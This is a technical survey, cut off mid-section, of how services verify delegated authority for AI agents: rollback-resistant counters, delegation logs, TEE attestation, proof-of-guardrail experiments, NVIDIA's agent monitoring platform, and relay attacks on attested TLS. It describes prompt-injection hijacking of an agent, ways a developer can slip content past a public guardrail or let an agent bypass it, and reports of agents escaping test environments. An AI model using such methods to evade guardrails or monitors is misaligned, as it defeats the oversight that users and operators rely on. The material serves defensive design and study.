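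Memoir's main obstacle was its hardware, the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers. The chip's specification required a counter to accept only one increase every five seconds. Its protected memory lasted about 100,000 writes, so writing once a second would wear it out in under 28 hours. A second version of Memoir writes only twice each time the computer starts, but needs a backup power supply. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) reports similar trouble with the counters for SGX, Intel's early TEE. One increase took about 60 milliseconds, which in a simulation limited a service to 12 operations per second. That might be enough for C alone, but not for all of R's customers.

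Several machines can do better by remembering for each other. In ROTE, the system that Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *ROTE*, designed for SGX, an attacker must reset every participating machine to defeat the protection. Nimble applies the same idea to a cloud service. R could use it as follows:

1. R saves each new count of calls as an entry in a ledger, which sits in ordinary cloud storage.
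2. Small programs called endorsers, each in its own TEE, remember the latest entry. They have no command for going back to an earlier one.
3. When R restarts, it asks for the latest entry and sends a random number with the request.
4. R accepts the answer only if enough endorsers have signed both the entry and the random number.

The random number stops the operator from reusing old signatures. With data in memory, Nimble handled about 50,000 requests per second at around three milliseconds each. With Microsoft's Azure storage spread over several locations, it handled about 3,000 writes per second at 30 milliseconds each. Even 30 milliseconds would be tolerable for an agent that makes ten calls in several minutes.

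Nimble adds less overhead if a program saves many changes as one entry, but a rollback can then erase the latest changes undetected. If R recorded calls in groups of a hundred, it could lose C's entire budget this way. *Rollbaccine* (2025) protects the disk instead of adding a ledger. In one test of file operations, it was 208 times as fast as Nimble without grouping. For data in a cloud storage service, though, the provider has to install Rollbaccine, while Nimble works with existing services.

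*HarborMaster*, by Mishra, Thomas and colleagues, describes a more recent approach that avoids much of the coordination. It builds on the observation that rollbacks violate causality. If one machine in a group has lost its record of an event, others may still hold results that depended on it. This suits a cluster whose machines all cooperate to find the error. It fits R's situation less well, because the outside party most likely to have a record of C's ten calls is C, which benefits when R loses its own.

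R's owner may also have a good reason to restore an old disk, for instance after a faulty update. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes a way to permit and record such rollbacks while blocking malicious ones, so it usefully complements systems that treat every old copy as an attack. For authority state, R would still have to reapply all the revocations and calls that came after the backup.

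### Logs and divergent histories

Nelson's draft relies on a log. Before an agent starts, the user signs a delegation receipt that contains the permitted actions, any prohibitions, a time window and a hash of the instructions that the agent's operator has supplied. The user then publishes the receipt in an append-only log, and later revocations go into the same log. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it:

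hᵢ = H(entryᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

If the host of the log changes entry 40, every later hash changes too, so anyone who saved the hash of entry 45 can detect the change. But the hashes don't prevent the host from changing or deleting records, and C may have downloaded the invoices before anyone with a saved hash checks the log.

Deleting the most recent entries is harder to notice, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The host can also show different histories to different parties. Suppose everyone agrees on entries 1 to 41. The host shows Maya's company an entry 42 that revokes T₁, and shows R a different entry 42 that contains an unrelated grant. Both chains are valid. The company believes it has cut off B, while R continues to accept B's delegations. Neither can find the problem alone, but they would see it if they compared their hashes for entry 42.

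Nelson acknowledges both weaknesses and recommends sending the log's latest hash to a separate log that independent parties monitor. Nimble can prevent the split before R acts on it. If two of three endorsers must sign each entry, any two pairs share at least one endorser, and a working endorser won't sign two different entries for the same position. A shared ledger also helps if the operator starts two copies of R at once, each with its own count. Both must add to the same ledger, so C can't get ten calls from each.

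The draft also covers changes in the user's own rights. A receipt can include a hash of the user's roles, groups and other permissions at the time of signing. The verifier later compares it with a hash of the current values, but only if the caller supplies those values. By default, a mismatch triggers a request for new approval instead of blocking the action. This lenient default is understandable, because the hashes differ whether Maya moves to another department or loses access to invoices, so a strict rule would often stop legitimate work.

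Whoever revokes a parent receipt chooses whether to revoke its children too. Leaving the children valid is useful if the company wants to remove B but let C finish, but it is dangerous if someone has stolen B's key, because Nelson's verifier checks the signature on C's parent receipt but not whether that receipt has been revoked. AgentCap checks revocation at every step, which seems the safer default for a service that doesn't know why the company revoked a receipt. Nelson's implementation is a prototype from Authproof, which also offers the protocol as a hosted service.

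### A compromised agent with valid tokens

Suppose Maya's company discovers at 11:04 that a malicious document has hijacked A. B and C are working normally, their tokens are valid, and nobody has revoked anything. Should R still answer C?

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, separate the most that an agent may do under its chain of grants, D, from what it may do at the moment, E(t). They compute the second from the first:

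E(t) = D ∩ (actions allowed in the job's current condition) ∩ (actions allowed given the agents' reported security)

The report of A's trouble can reduce what C may do without changing any token, and good news can never give C more than D. Policy decides which agents matter for which actions. In Khan and Syed's example, C may read and write, and A's condition matters only for writing:

| Situation | Decision |
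|---|---|
| All agents are normal | C may read and write |
| A's security has deteriorated | C may read but not write |
| The report on A is missing or too old | C may not write |
| C has taken in untrusted content | C may not write for this job; other jobs continue |
| An agent outside the chain has deteriorated | No change |

Problems can also spread up the delegation chain. If C reads a malicious document, the policy can restrict what B does with C's results without restricting B's unrelated work.

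The company could revoke A's grant. In AgentCap, a third anomaly would have much the same effect, because every chain that passes through A's revoked tokens would fail. Khan and Syed's approach is more selective and easier to reverse, but it depends on choosing the right policy. In Maya's chain the danger is that someone reads the invoices, so a rule that lets C continue reading would leave that danger in place. R should also take into account when A was hijacked, because if it happened before A signed T₁, an attacker may have chosen the whole job.

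Khan and Syed prove that their rules never enlarge a grant, which follows directly from taking the intersection. They have not tested the system, and they assume that someone else detects the compromise, reports it promptly and protects the report. Refusing requests when a report is missing is cautious, but it lets anyone who can block reports stop the work.

That assumption about reporting is hard to satisfy between organizations, because R would have to rely on Maya's company to detect that A is compromised and to admit it quickly to an outside service. A can't be relied on to report its own compromise, because an attacker who controls A can make it report that all is well.

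## What hardware attestation adds and what it leaves out

To learn whether A's software is intact, R needs evidence that this software cannot alter. The processor can provide some of it.

On an ordinary server, the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that divides one computer into several virtual machines) can read and change the memory of everything they run, so a dishonest cloud operator can copy B's signing key. In a TEE, the processor encrypts the protected program's memory with a key that stays in the chip, and it stops other software, including the hypervisor, from reading or changing the contents. The operator still controls the power, the network and the disk, so it can stop the program, delay its messages or give it old data.

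Isolation doesn't help if the operator loads a malicious program into the TEE instead of the expected one, because the processor will protect either program equally well. Remote attestation is meant to expose the substitution. The processor signs a statement of what it loaded, and a remote party checks it.

### The roles in an attestation

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, which the IETF published in January 2023, define the roles that most later work uses. If Maya's company wants to check A's runtime before it issues the root grant, the roles are as follows:

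| Role | Task | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | A's runtime |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester's hardware produces reliable evidence | The chip's maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The publisher of A's software |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A service that the company trusts |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The company, and later R |

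The company could also do the verifier's work itself. If it uses an outside verifier, it can arrange the exchange in two ways. In the passport model, A's runtime sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, A's runtime sends the evidence to the company, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer.

The passport model suits R better, because R can check a stored result without contacting anyone, just as it checks the tokens. The result can also have the same format for every make of chip, so R doesn't need separate software for Intel's and AMD's evidence. But R has to trust the verifier, and a stored result doesn't reflect anything that happened after the verifier signed it.

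### One report from start to finish

The exchange between Maya's company and A's runtime could work like this:

1. The processor loads A's software into the TEE and hashes the code and configuration. The hash is the measurement *m*, which the software cannot change afterward.
2. The company sends a random challenge *n* that it has never used before.
3. The software generates a key pair inside the TEE. It keeps the private key sk_A in protected memory and computes *d* = H(*n* ‖ pk_A), where pk_A is the public key.
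4. The software asks the processor for an attestation report and supplies *d* for the report's free field. On Intel and AMD chips this field holds only 64 bytes, which is why the software supplies a hash.
5. The chip signs *m*, *d* and its own firmware version with its attestation key.
6. A's runtime sends the report, pk_A and the chip's certificates to the attestation verifier.
7. The verifier checks that the certificates lead back to the chip's maker, that the signature is valid, that the firmware is recent enough, and that *m* is on its list of expected measurements. It then recomputes *d* from the challenge and the public key.

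Without the challenge, the operator could save a report, replace the program and keep sending the saved copy. If the report didn't include the public key, the operator could send A's genuine report with its own key. The firmware check is necessary because a genuine chip with old firmware may have a published flaw that lets the operator read protected memory.

A timestamp could replace the challenge, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock. They also note that the values in a report can be much older than its signature. The challenge proves that the chip signed recently, but *m* describes the program at startup, perhaps weeks earlier. *m* does not change if an attacker has since used a bug to take over the running program.

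### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and GPUs

TEEs differ in how much software they protect, and so in what a measurement covers.

| Type | Examples | What it protects | What the initial measurement covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process enclave | Intel SGX | One part of an application | That part's starting code and data |
| Confidential virtual machine | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA | A whole operating system and its applications | The machine's starting memory, often just its firmware and perhaps the kernel |
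| Confidential GPU | NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Data and computation on the graphics processor | The GPU's own firmware and settings |

An enclave's security depends on the processor, a few special enclaves involved in attestation, and the enclave's own code. It doesn't depend on the operating system or other applications, as *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023) explains. But developers have to divide a program into protected and unprotected parts. Confidential virtual machines run existing software without this division, which *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) gives as their advantage.

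The price is a longer chain of measurements. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes four levels: the physical chip, the platform's firmware, the guest system and the workload. At each level, software measures the next component before starting it. TDX and Arm CCA provide extra registers for this purpose. When the guest loads a component, it updates a register *r*:

*r*′ = H(*r* ‖ H(component))

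The guest can add to the register but not remove anything from it, so a malicious component cannot erase the record of its own loading. SEV-SNP measures the guest only at launch, so measuring later components requires an addition such as a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that Memoir used.

According to Red Hat (2026), the GPU checks its own firmware before the operating system can communicate with it, and its attestation report shows the user that it is a genuine NVIDIA device with confidential computing. This matters if Maya's company wants to keep prompts and model weights secret while a large model runs. The report does not identify the agent or its delegation rules, which run on the main processor and need that processor's TEE.

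A small enclave looks like the best choice for signing delegations, because *m* then covers the code that makes the decision and little else. Many companies will probably choose a confidential virtual machine anyway, because it is easier to set up.

### A delegation key that only the policy code can use

With such a report, a signature can prove more than possession of a key. Maya's company splits A's runtime into two parts. The language model and its tools run in one part and propose delegations. A small policy program runs alone in a TEE and holds A's delegation key, sk_A. When the agent proposes a grant for B, the policy program compares it with A's own grant, checks for revocations, applies the company's rules and signs T₁ only if every check succeeds. The company verifies the report before naming pk_A in T₀.

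The argument for accepting T₁ now goes as follows:

1. The report shows that a program with measurement *m* put pk_A in the report.
2. That program generated sk_A itself and never releases it.
3. That program signs a grant only after its checks succeed.
4. The signature on T₁ is valid under pk_A.

Therefore the policy program approved T₁. This addresses R's fifth question, whether the software that issued the grants was intact. A cloud operator can no longer copy A's key from memory. If the operator replaces the policy program, the replacement has a different measurement and cannot access sk_A.

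The chip provides evidence only for the first step. The claims about what the program does with its key come from the program's source code, so R, or someone R trusts, has to read that code.

The report also doesn't show whose copy of the program it describes. An attacker can rent a similar machine, load the same program and get an equally good report for a different key. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point with the example of a corporate network that checks laptops' health but still wouldn't admit every healthy laptop. R accepts pk_A because T₀ names it, and the report adds information about the software behind that key. The company can send R the report with the chain so that R can repeat the checks, but R has to take the company's word that the challenge was new.

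*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) proposes the design closest to this one. A separate program, the authenticator, holds the agent's keys and signs requests, and the language model never receives a key. A person signs a mandate with a passkey, the kind of credential that replaces passwords on websites. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, the expiry time and the weakest key protection allowed. An agent may delegate only if its mandate permits it. The child mandate must be narrower and may not lower the required key protection, and each agent's key needs its own attestation.

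Ganesan defines four levels of protection so that a service doesn't have to understand each chip:

- Level 3: the key is in a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, and the processor measures the runtime.
- Level 2: the key is in a dedicated security chip, but the host's software is not isolated.
- Level 1: the key is in the operating system's ordinary key store, or the agent has only a cloud identity.
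- Level 0: the key is in plain software.

Only level 3 protects against a dishonest operator, who at level 2 might still be able to request signatures. Ganesan therefore excludes attackers with administrator rights on a developer's laptop, where the design typically reaches level 2. In the cloud, a key service releases keys only to software with the expected measurement. If that service keeps copies, R has to trust it too, which is a reason to create the key inside the TEE instead. Ganesan has not fully implemented the design, so no one has measured its speed or its resistance to attacks.

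### When A checks B

A can use the same procedure before delegating. Its policy program sends B's runtime a challenge, receives a report that contains B's public key, checks the measurement, and only then names the key in T₁. This check shows that B's operator cannot simply copy the key, and that B's software is a version that narrows grants before passing them to C. If B fails the check, A can refuse to delegate or give B a smaller grant.

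B may also want to check A before accepting work or revealing anything about itself. Birkholz and colleagues allow attestation in both directions but note that one side must go first, and its evidence must be safe to show to a party it hasn't verified. An attacker can learn from the evidence which firmware a machine runs and so which flaws to try. It seems sensible for the side whose software is already public to go first, since it reveals the least.

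The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, from September 2026, describes a similar check for releasing the key that decrypts a model's weights. The model's builder approves certain measurements. A key broker sends a challenge to the customer's server, checks the report and encrypts the model key to a temporary public key in that report. Someone who merely relays another server's report gets a key they can't read. The server must also renew its authorization regularly, or stop and erase the model key.

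In the foundation's demonstration, the broker released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused to release it when the measurement changed. The demonstration used synthetic evidence and no TEE, so it tested the broker's rule but not the hardware or the encrypted delivery.

### Correct code, a captive key and current state

The argument for T₁ depends on four premises: the policy code is correct, its key cannot leave the TEE, its stored state is current, and the verifier knows the right measurement. If any of these is false, R can receive a valid report and signature for a grant that it should refuse.

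A measurement identifies code but does not show whether the code is correct. If A's policy program does not check for a missing row limit, it will sign an unlimited grant for B, and *m* will still match because the faulty program is the one the company approved. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a program with a function for exporting keys, which attestation does not remove. Keeping the program small helps because reviewers can read a few hundred lines more carefully than an operating system.

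The key can also escape through a bug, for example if a malformed request makes the program return part of its memory. Attacks on the hardware can defeat this premise even if the code is perfect. A more ordinary problem is that the policy program loses sk_A when its machine restarts, unless it has saved an encrypted copy on disk. The simplest approach is never to save it. After a restart, the program then creates a new key and the company issues a new T₀, which requires one more report and one more signature.

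The state premise fails if the operator restores an old disk. The attestation report doesn't reveal this because *m* covers the program but not the data it reads later.

### A container loaded after the measurement

The company can find the right measurement by building A's policy program from source and computing *m* itself, if the build gives identical bytes every time. It can't do this for firmware whose source is secret, so it has to accept a measurement from the cloud provider, who may be the party it wants to check. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* cites recommendations from national cybersecurity agencies that treat open firmware as a prerequisite for independent checks.

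A confidential virtual machine often starts with a general-purpose system and downloads the container afterward. If the measurement *m* covers only the general-purpose system, a machine running A's policy program and a machine running a program that signs everything will have the same *m*, and the attestation verifier will accept both.

The guest system has to close this gap. It can add the container's hash to a register before starting the container, or it can enforce a policy that lists the permitted containers, with a hash of the policy in the report. Red Hat's confidential containers receive certificates, keys and an optional policy when they start, so customers don't need to build them into the virtual machine's image. One image can then serve many customers, but its measurement is the same whichever policy a customer supplies, so a verifier also has to check the evidence for the startup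 data.

A policy listed in an attestation is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. *SoK* (2025), a study of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, found that Azure's confidential container groups included a policy on permitted container layers in their attestation. But the utility virtual machine that enforced the policy was closed-source Microsoft software that customers could not attest. Customers therefore had to trust Microsoft to apply the policy, even if they wanted protection from Microsoft itself. The study dates from March 2025, and Azure may have changed since.

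### A routine software update

A one-line security fix changes the measurement as completely as an attacker's change to the code would. If A's publisher fixes a bug at 11:03 and R's list of accepted measurements dates from 11:00, R will reject the fixed version and still accept the faulty one.

R could accept any version that the publisher has signed. This avoids interruptions, but R then relies on the publisher not to sign a malicious version, even under pressure. R also needs a minimum version number, because an attacker might run an old signed version with a known flaw. If R instead insists on exact measurements, it has to keep its list of accepted measurements current and remove flawed versions promptly. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of a report similarly depends on how current its reference list is.

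The lists can grow quickly. With three acceptable versions of the firmware, four of the kernel and five of the policy program, a single combined hash has 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 acceptable values. If separate registers record the three components, R needs to list only 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 values. R should still reject combinations of these versions that don't work safely together.

An update doesn't have to interrupt Maya's job. The new policy program creates its own key, and the company issues a new root grant for it. Tokens signed with the old key stay valid until they expire, so B and C can finish their work. If the update fixes a serious flaw, the company should revoke the old grant immediately, because the flaw may already have led the old program to sign something it shouldn't have.

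Software can also change without an official update, such as when an attacker exploits a running program. Repeated attestation might detect such changes if something measures the program again, but signing the startup measurement again would not. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) was still a draft for public review in May.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

Rules such as "no harmful content" are hard to code correctly, and an experiment from March 2026 shows how this limits attestation. People who use an online agent can't see whether its developer runs the advertised guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, responses or tool calls. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a TEE to let the developer prove that the guardrail is running.

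Their system puts a public guardrail inside a public wrapper program that handles all the agent's inputs and outputs. The TEE measures the wrapper, which then loads the developer's private agent. For each user message *x* and response *r*, the TEE signs a report that contains the measurement and Hash(*x*, *r*). The user computes the expected measurement from the public code and compares both values. The developer's prompts stay secret because the wrapper loads the agent after the measurement. This late loading is deliberate and is sound as long as the wrapper controls whatever it loads.

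Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Their two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, which classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks facts through web searches.

| Step | Ordinary machine | With the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Response to the same prompts | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
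| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Response to the same prompts | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Each report took another 98 milliseconds to create and 5 to verify. With report creation included, the delay averaged 34% across the two sets of prompts. Response times varied widely, so the percentages for each set are rough. The TEE needed a machine that cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of 1.04, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the whole guardrail system had to fit in memory. The hourly price is still low, and a policy program that only compares limits should need less memory.

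The researchers then changed a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the agent's response in 100. Verification caught all 210 changes. As with AIP's repeated attacks, this result mostly confirms that the software checks hashes and signatures correctly.

The guardrails themselves performed much worse. Llama Guard found only 54% of the unsafe content, so a user could receive an unsafe response with valid proof that the guardrail had checked it. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also search in private for wording that gets past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that shows its proof while misleading its readers. They say the system should not be advertised as proof of safety.

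The private agent may also be able to bypass the guardrail from inside, without changing the measurement, if the wrapper lets it run arbitrary commands. Jin and colleagues suggest loading only prompts, not executable code.

The paper mentions outside services more briefly, but these weaken the proof considerably. The wrapper called Llama Guard on another company's servers instead of running it in the TEE, so the measurement covered the wrapper's code but not the model. The wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but the user has to trust whatever model that service runs. The user must also trust Amazon, whose hypervisor measures the enclave, so this setup doesn't work if Amazon is the operator the user wants to check.

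Maya's policy program has an easier task. It can determine exactly whether 200 rows is within a limit of 1,000, and it can do so inside the TEE without calling a language model. Attestation is therefore much more useful for checking limits than for judging content, but it still can't show that C needed the invoices or used them properly.

*Attestation is All You Need* (November 2026) describes AEGIS, a system meant to cover behavior directly for agents on shared supercomputers. It attests whether an agent's observed actions fit constraints derived from its authorized job, and it looks for patterns across several agents. In Maya's case, such a system might detect C reading invoices from suppliers unrelated to the job. Someone still has to turn the job into constraints, and R would need evidence that the observer itself was intact.

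### What current products check

NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform is the most prominent product that combines agent permissions with hardware controls. NVIDIA (2026) announced it on September 28, after several AI labs had reported that agents escaped their test environments. Its two main parts are OpenShell, an open-source runtime that confines each agent to a sandbox on the main processor, and Sentry, which runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor on the machine's only path to the language model.

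In an October post on OpenShell, NVIDIA (2026) describes a supervisor outside the sandbox that checks outgoing requests and controls access to credentials. A "policy prover" checks that a policy's permissions stay within limits set by the organization, much as R checks a child token against its parent. On November 10, CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, accepted OpenShell into its Sandbox, the entry stage for new projects.

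Unlike a TEE, Sentry reads the agent's network traffic, inspects the host's memory from outside and can isolate an agent within milliseconds, according to NVIDIA (2026). If an attacker starts a new process after launch, the TEE's launch measurement does not change, but Sentry might detect the process. Sentry's network gateway decrypts TLS traffic, so an agent that connects to R through it would have to sign its requests instead of using mutual TLS.

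NVIDIA's documents use "attested" for several kinds of check. The *DOCA SDK Documentation* applies it to "insights" that BlueField gets by reading memory, such as lists of processes and hashes of running programs. The *Security And Governance Model*, part of NVIDIA's design for agent workspaces, mentions "policy attestation" for each tool call. *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory* describes a signed policy as "attested at boot, verified per-call".

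| What NVIDIA calls attested | What happens | Is it attestation in the sense used here? |
|---|---|---|
| Insights from memory | BlueField inspects programs on the host | Only if the card signs the result for an outside verifier, with a fresh challenge |
| Policy, for each call | The runtime compares a tool call with a signed policy | No |
| Policy, at boot | The workspace checks the policy when it starts | Only if a hardware-signed measurement covers the policy and the code that enforces it |
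| Workspace identity | The workspace receives a device identity | Yes, if a TPM or TEE supplies the evidence |

The last row depends on the customer. *Security And Governance Model* lists a provider of TPM, SEV-SNP or TDX attestation as an "integration dependency" and treats confidential computing as an optional layer. It leaves protection against a compromised hypervisor to the cloud provider. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) also describes the platform's hardware monitoring as optional.

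The workspace design does handle delegation. NVIDIA's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* describes a signed record for each job. The record names the task, resources, tools and duration, and the runtime enforces it at every tool call. But the credential for a tool call is "runtime/software-attested", which need not involve hardware. As NVIDIA describes it, the standard platform lets a company supervise its own agents, though it doesn't by itself give R a report that ties A's delegation key to measured policy code.

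According to TechIntelPro's *Fortanix Brings Secure Agentic AI to NVIDIA Confidential GPUs* (2025), NVIDIA and the security company Fortanix advertise a platform for agents that runs on confidential GPUs and uses composite attestation, which combines evidence from several processors. This is attestation in the sense used here, but it would help R only if the evidence also covered the program that signs delegations.

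Many companies may already have suitable hardware. *When Agents Handle Secrets* cites a 2025 survey by the market researcher IDC in which 18% of organizations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it. Companies would still have to write the policy program, publish its measurements and get services such as R to check them.

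## Binding an attestation report to the right machine and connection

A genuine attestation report can come from a machine other than the one at the end of the connection. Suppose A connects to B's runtime to hand over part of Maya's job and asks for a report before sending anything. Another machine intercepts the connection, forwards A's challenge to the real B and passes B's report back to A. The report comes from a real chip, answers A's new challenge and contains the expected measurement, but A's messages go to the intercepting machine.

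A relay attack works if the report covers only the challenge. When A checks B, the report also includes B's public key, so a machine in the middle would need the matching private key, which it doesn't have. But A still has to know that the key belongs to the operator it intended to reach, and the protection disappears if B's private key leaks.

### Attesting before, during or after the handshake

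Attested TLS combines attestation with a TLS connection. In an ordinary TLS 1.3 handshake between A and B:

1. A sends a random value and a key share gˣ, where x is a new secret number.
2. B answers with its own random value and key share gʸ. Both sides can now compute the shared secret gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper who sees only gˣ and gʸ cannot feasibly do so. A and B use this secret to encrypt the rest of the handshake.
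3. B sends its certificate and signs the messages so far with its TLS signing key.
4. Both sides confirm that they saw the same messages, and derive the keys that will encrypt A's data.

Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, sorts the designs by when the chip signs the report:

| Timing | How A gets B's report | What has to change | Attacks known in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | B obtains a report on its TLS public key in advance and puts it in its certificate | Certificate issuing and the application | Replay and diversion |
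| During the handshake | B obtains a report after A's first message and sends it with its certificate | TLS and the application | Diversion and relay |
| After the handshake | B sends a report through the finished connection | The application | None |

In the leading design for attestation after the handshake, the report covers exported keying material, a value that both ends compute from the secrets of the established connection and that differs for every connection. In February 2026, Sardar, a co-author of the design, described its formal analysis as still in progress. The "none" in the table therefore means that nobody had reported an attack, which is weaker than a proof of security.

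### A connection to the wrong operator's machine

In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects a client's connection from the intended operator to another machine, and the client accepts it. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, AsiaCCS 2026) reports such attacks on Intel's RA-TLS, which attests before the handshake, and on TLS-a, an IETF draft that attests during it.

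Both protocols send attestation evidence in place of an ordinary certificate, so nothing in the handshake ties the server to a name. In a February 2025 message to the IETF's TLS group, Sardar gave the example of a customer who wants to reach a bank. The customer learns that the server runs the expected software, but not that it belongs to the bank.

The attacker always needs a way to redirect the connection, and may otherwise need only a genuine TEE that runs the same software. That software would still protect its memory, but a different owner would control it. The attack is much worse if the attacker has the attestation key of one compromised machine, which can be anywhere. With that key, the attacker can sign a report for any measurement and run any program. Sardar adds that a dishonest cloud provider has no incentive to report the compromise and get the key revoked.

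The researchers used ProVerif, a program that treats cryptographic functions as perfect and searches for exchanges of messages that violate a stated property. Sardar (2025) gave these results to the IETF:

| Property | RA-TLS | TLS-a |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can alter the report | Yes | Yes |
| The report is fresh | No | Yes |
| The protocol protects the attestation key | Yes | Yes |
| The protocol protects the temporary TLS signing key | Yes | Yes |
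| The protocol protects the client's encryption key | Yes | Yes |
| The client reaches the intended server (two versions) | No | No |
| The report belongs to this connection (three versions) | No | No |
| Both sides agree on all parameters | No | No |

The remedy is to keep the ordinary certificate and add the report to it. An attacker would then have to compromise B's own machine instead of any machine of the same type. One difficulty is that the signature in step 3 proves possession of only one key, while this remedy involves two.

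This part of the research is undisputed. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer design for attesting during the handshake and recommends using certificates and attestation together.

Maya's chain gives R similar protection. R accepts C's key because B named it in T₂, and an attacker who steals an attestation key from another machine still can't sign with C's key. A has no such protection when it chooses B, so if it accepts any machine with the right measurement, it may name a stranger's key in T₁.

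### A genuine report for the wrong connection

In a relay attack, the attacker presents a genuine report for a connection that the report doesn't belong to. If the report covers only a random value, the attacker needs to intercept the connection and get a genuine machine to answer. If the report also covers B's TLS public key, the attacker needs B's TLS signing key as well. With that key, the attacker can complete the handshake with A while the real B supplies the report.

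Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, analyzed this attack for the ESORICS conference, again with ProVerif. They tested whether a report belongs to one connection:

Accepts(*report*, *k*) and Produces(*report*, *k*′) ⇒ *k* = *k*′

In words, if a client accepts a report on a connection with secret *k*, and the attested server produced that report on a connection with secret *k*′, the two secrets must be equal. There are three levels, depending on which secret has to match:

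| Level | Secret | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared secret gˣʸ | The two key shares |
| 2 | The client's key for the handshake | The complete first messages from both sides |
| 3 | The client's key for application data | All messages up to the end of the server's part of the handshake |

Level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1. A needs level 3 because the key at that level encrypts the data A sends to B.

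The researchers tried four values a report might cover: the client's random value from the handshake, a separate attestation challenge, the server's TLS public key, and the "early exporter", which TLS computes from the client's first message. They also tried three combinations: the challenge with the early exporter, the challenge with the public key, and all three. They found relay attacks on all seven. In the March message, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, Sardar (2026) reported that the mechanisms the researchers had examined failed even at level 1.

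The result assumes that the attacker can obtain the server's TLS signing key, and Sardar states that any binding to the public key depends on this key not leaking. Someone who has that key could also impersonate B in an ordinary TLS connection. Attestation therefore added no protection once the key had leaked, although customers often adopt it because they don't trust the machine's operator. The analysis began from a version in which the researchers had already fixed the diversion attacks, so those fixes do not prevent relay attacks.

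### CVE-2026-33697 and the repairs

The relay flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities in March 2026 as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, it affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, and an attacker needs physical access or an advanced attack on the processor to extract the TLS signing key.

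Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an IETF draft from September, list the responses:

| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| March | Cocos AI publishes an advisory and rates the flaw 7.8 |
| July | The Confidential Computing Consortium archives its vulnerable demonstration code |
| July | The authors of TLS-a withdraw their draft |
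| July | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory for its product Contrast, rated 7.4 |
| August | Cocos AI publishes two more advisories, both rated 9.1 |
| September | Privasys publishes seven advisories and moves two libraries to attestation after the handshake |

The September draft still described Contrast and Meta's AI service as vulnerable. Meta's service originally relied on the client's random value from the handshake. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the service extensively, but without formal methods, and did not find the relay attack. Meta's updated specification combines a challenge with the server's public key, which is another of the seven insecure mechanisms.

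The 14 published entries counted in the draft represent fewer than 14 separate discoveries. Three are the same Cocos AI flaw listed in three catalogues, and seven come from Privasys, mostly for the same mistake in different software. Edgeless Systems' most severe advisory concerns policies that miss some substitutions of software images, which is a different problem from relaying a report.

Sardar and colleagues also write that attestation during the handshake fails "even without physical access". That seems to conflict with OffSeq's description, but the later advisories include simpler mistakes. In one, Cocos AI could accept evidence from AMD chips whose binding-value field was empty. An attacker might exploit a flaw like that without extracting any key.

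### Does attestation belong after the handshake?

The critics object mainly to the timing. B normally sends its report before the handshake finishes, when the key for application data does not yet exist and A has not yet authenticated B. Sardar and colleagues call this binding evidence to an unauthenticated peer, and say that attestation during the handshake can reach level 2 at most. They also argue that it adds needless complexity. A long connection needs new reports over time, so both sides must be able to attest after the handshake anyway. If one report is enough, B can send it right after the connection opens.

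Sheffer and colleagues reply that their current design already prevents relays. The report covers a binder, which both sides compute from the opening messages and B's TLS public key:

base = KDF("attestation base", Hash(ClientHello … ServerHello))

binder = KDF(base, "attestation", Hash(pk_B))

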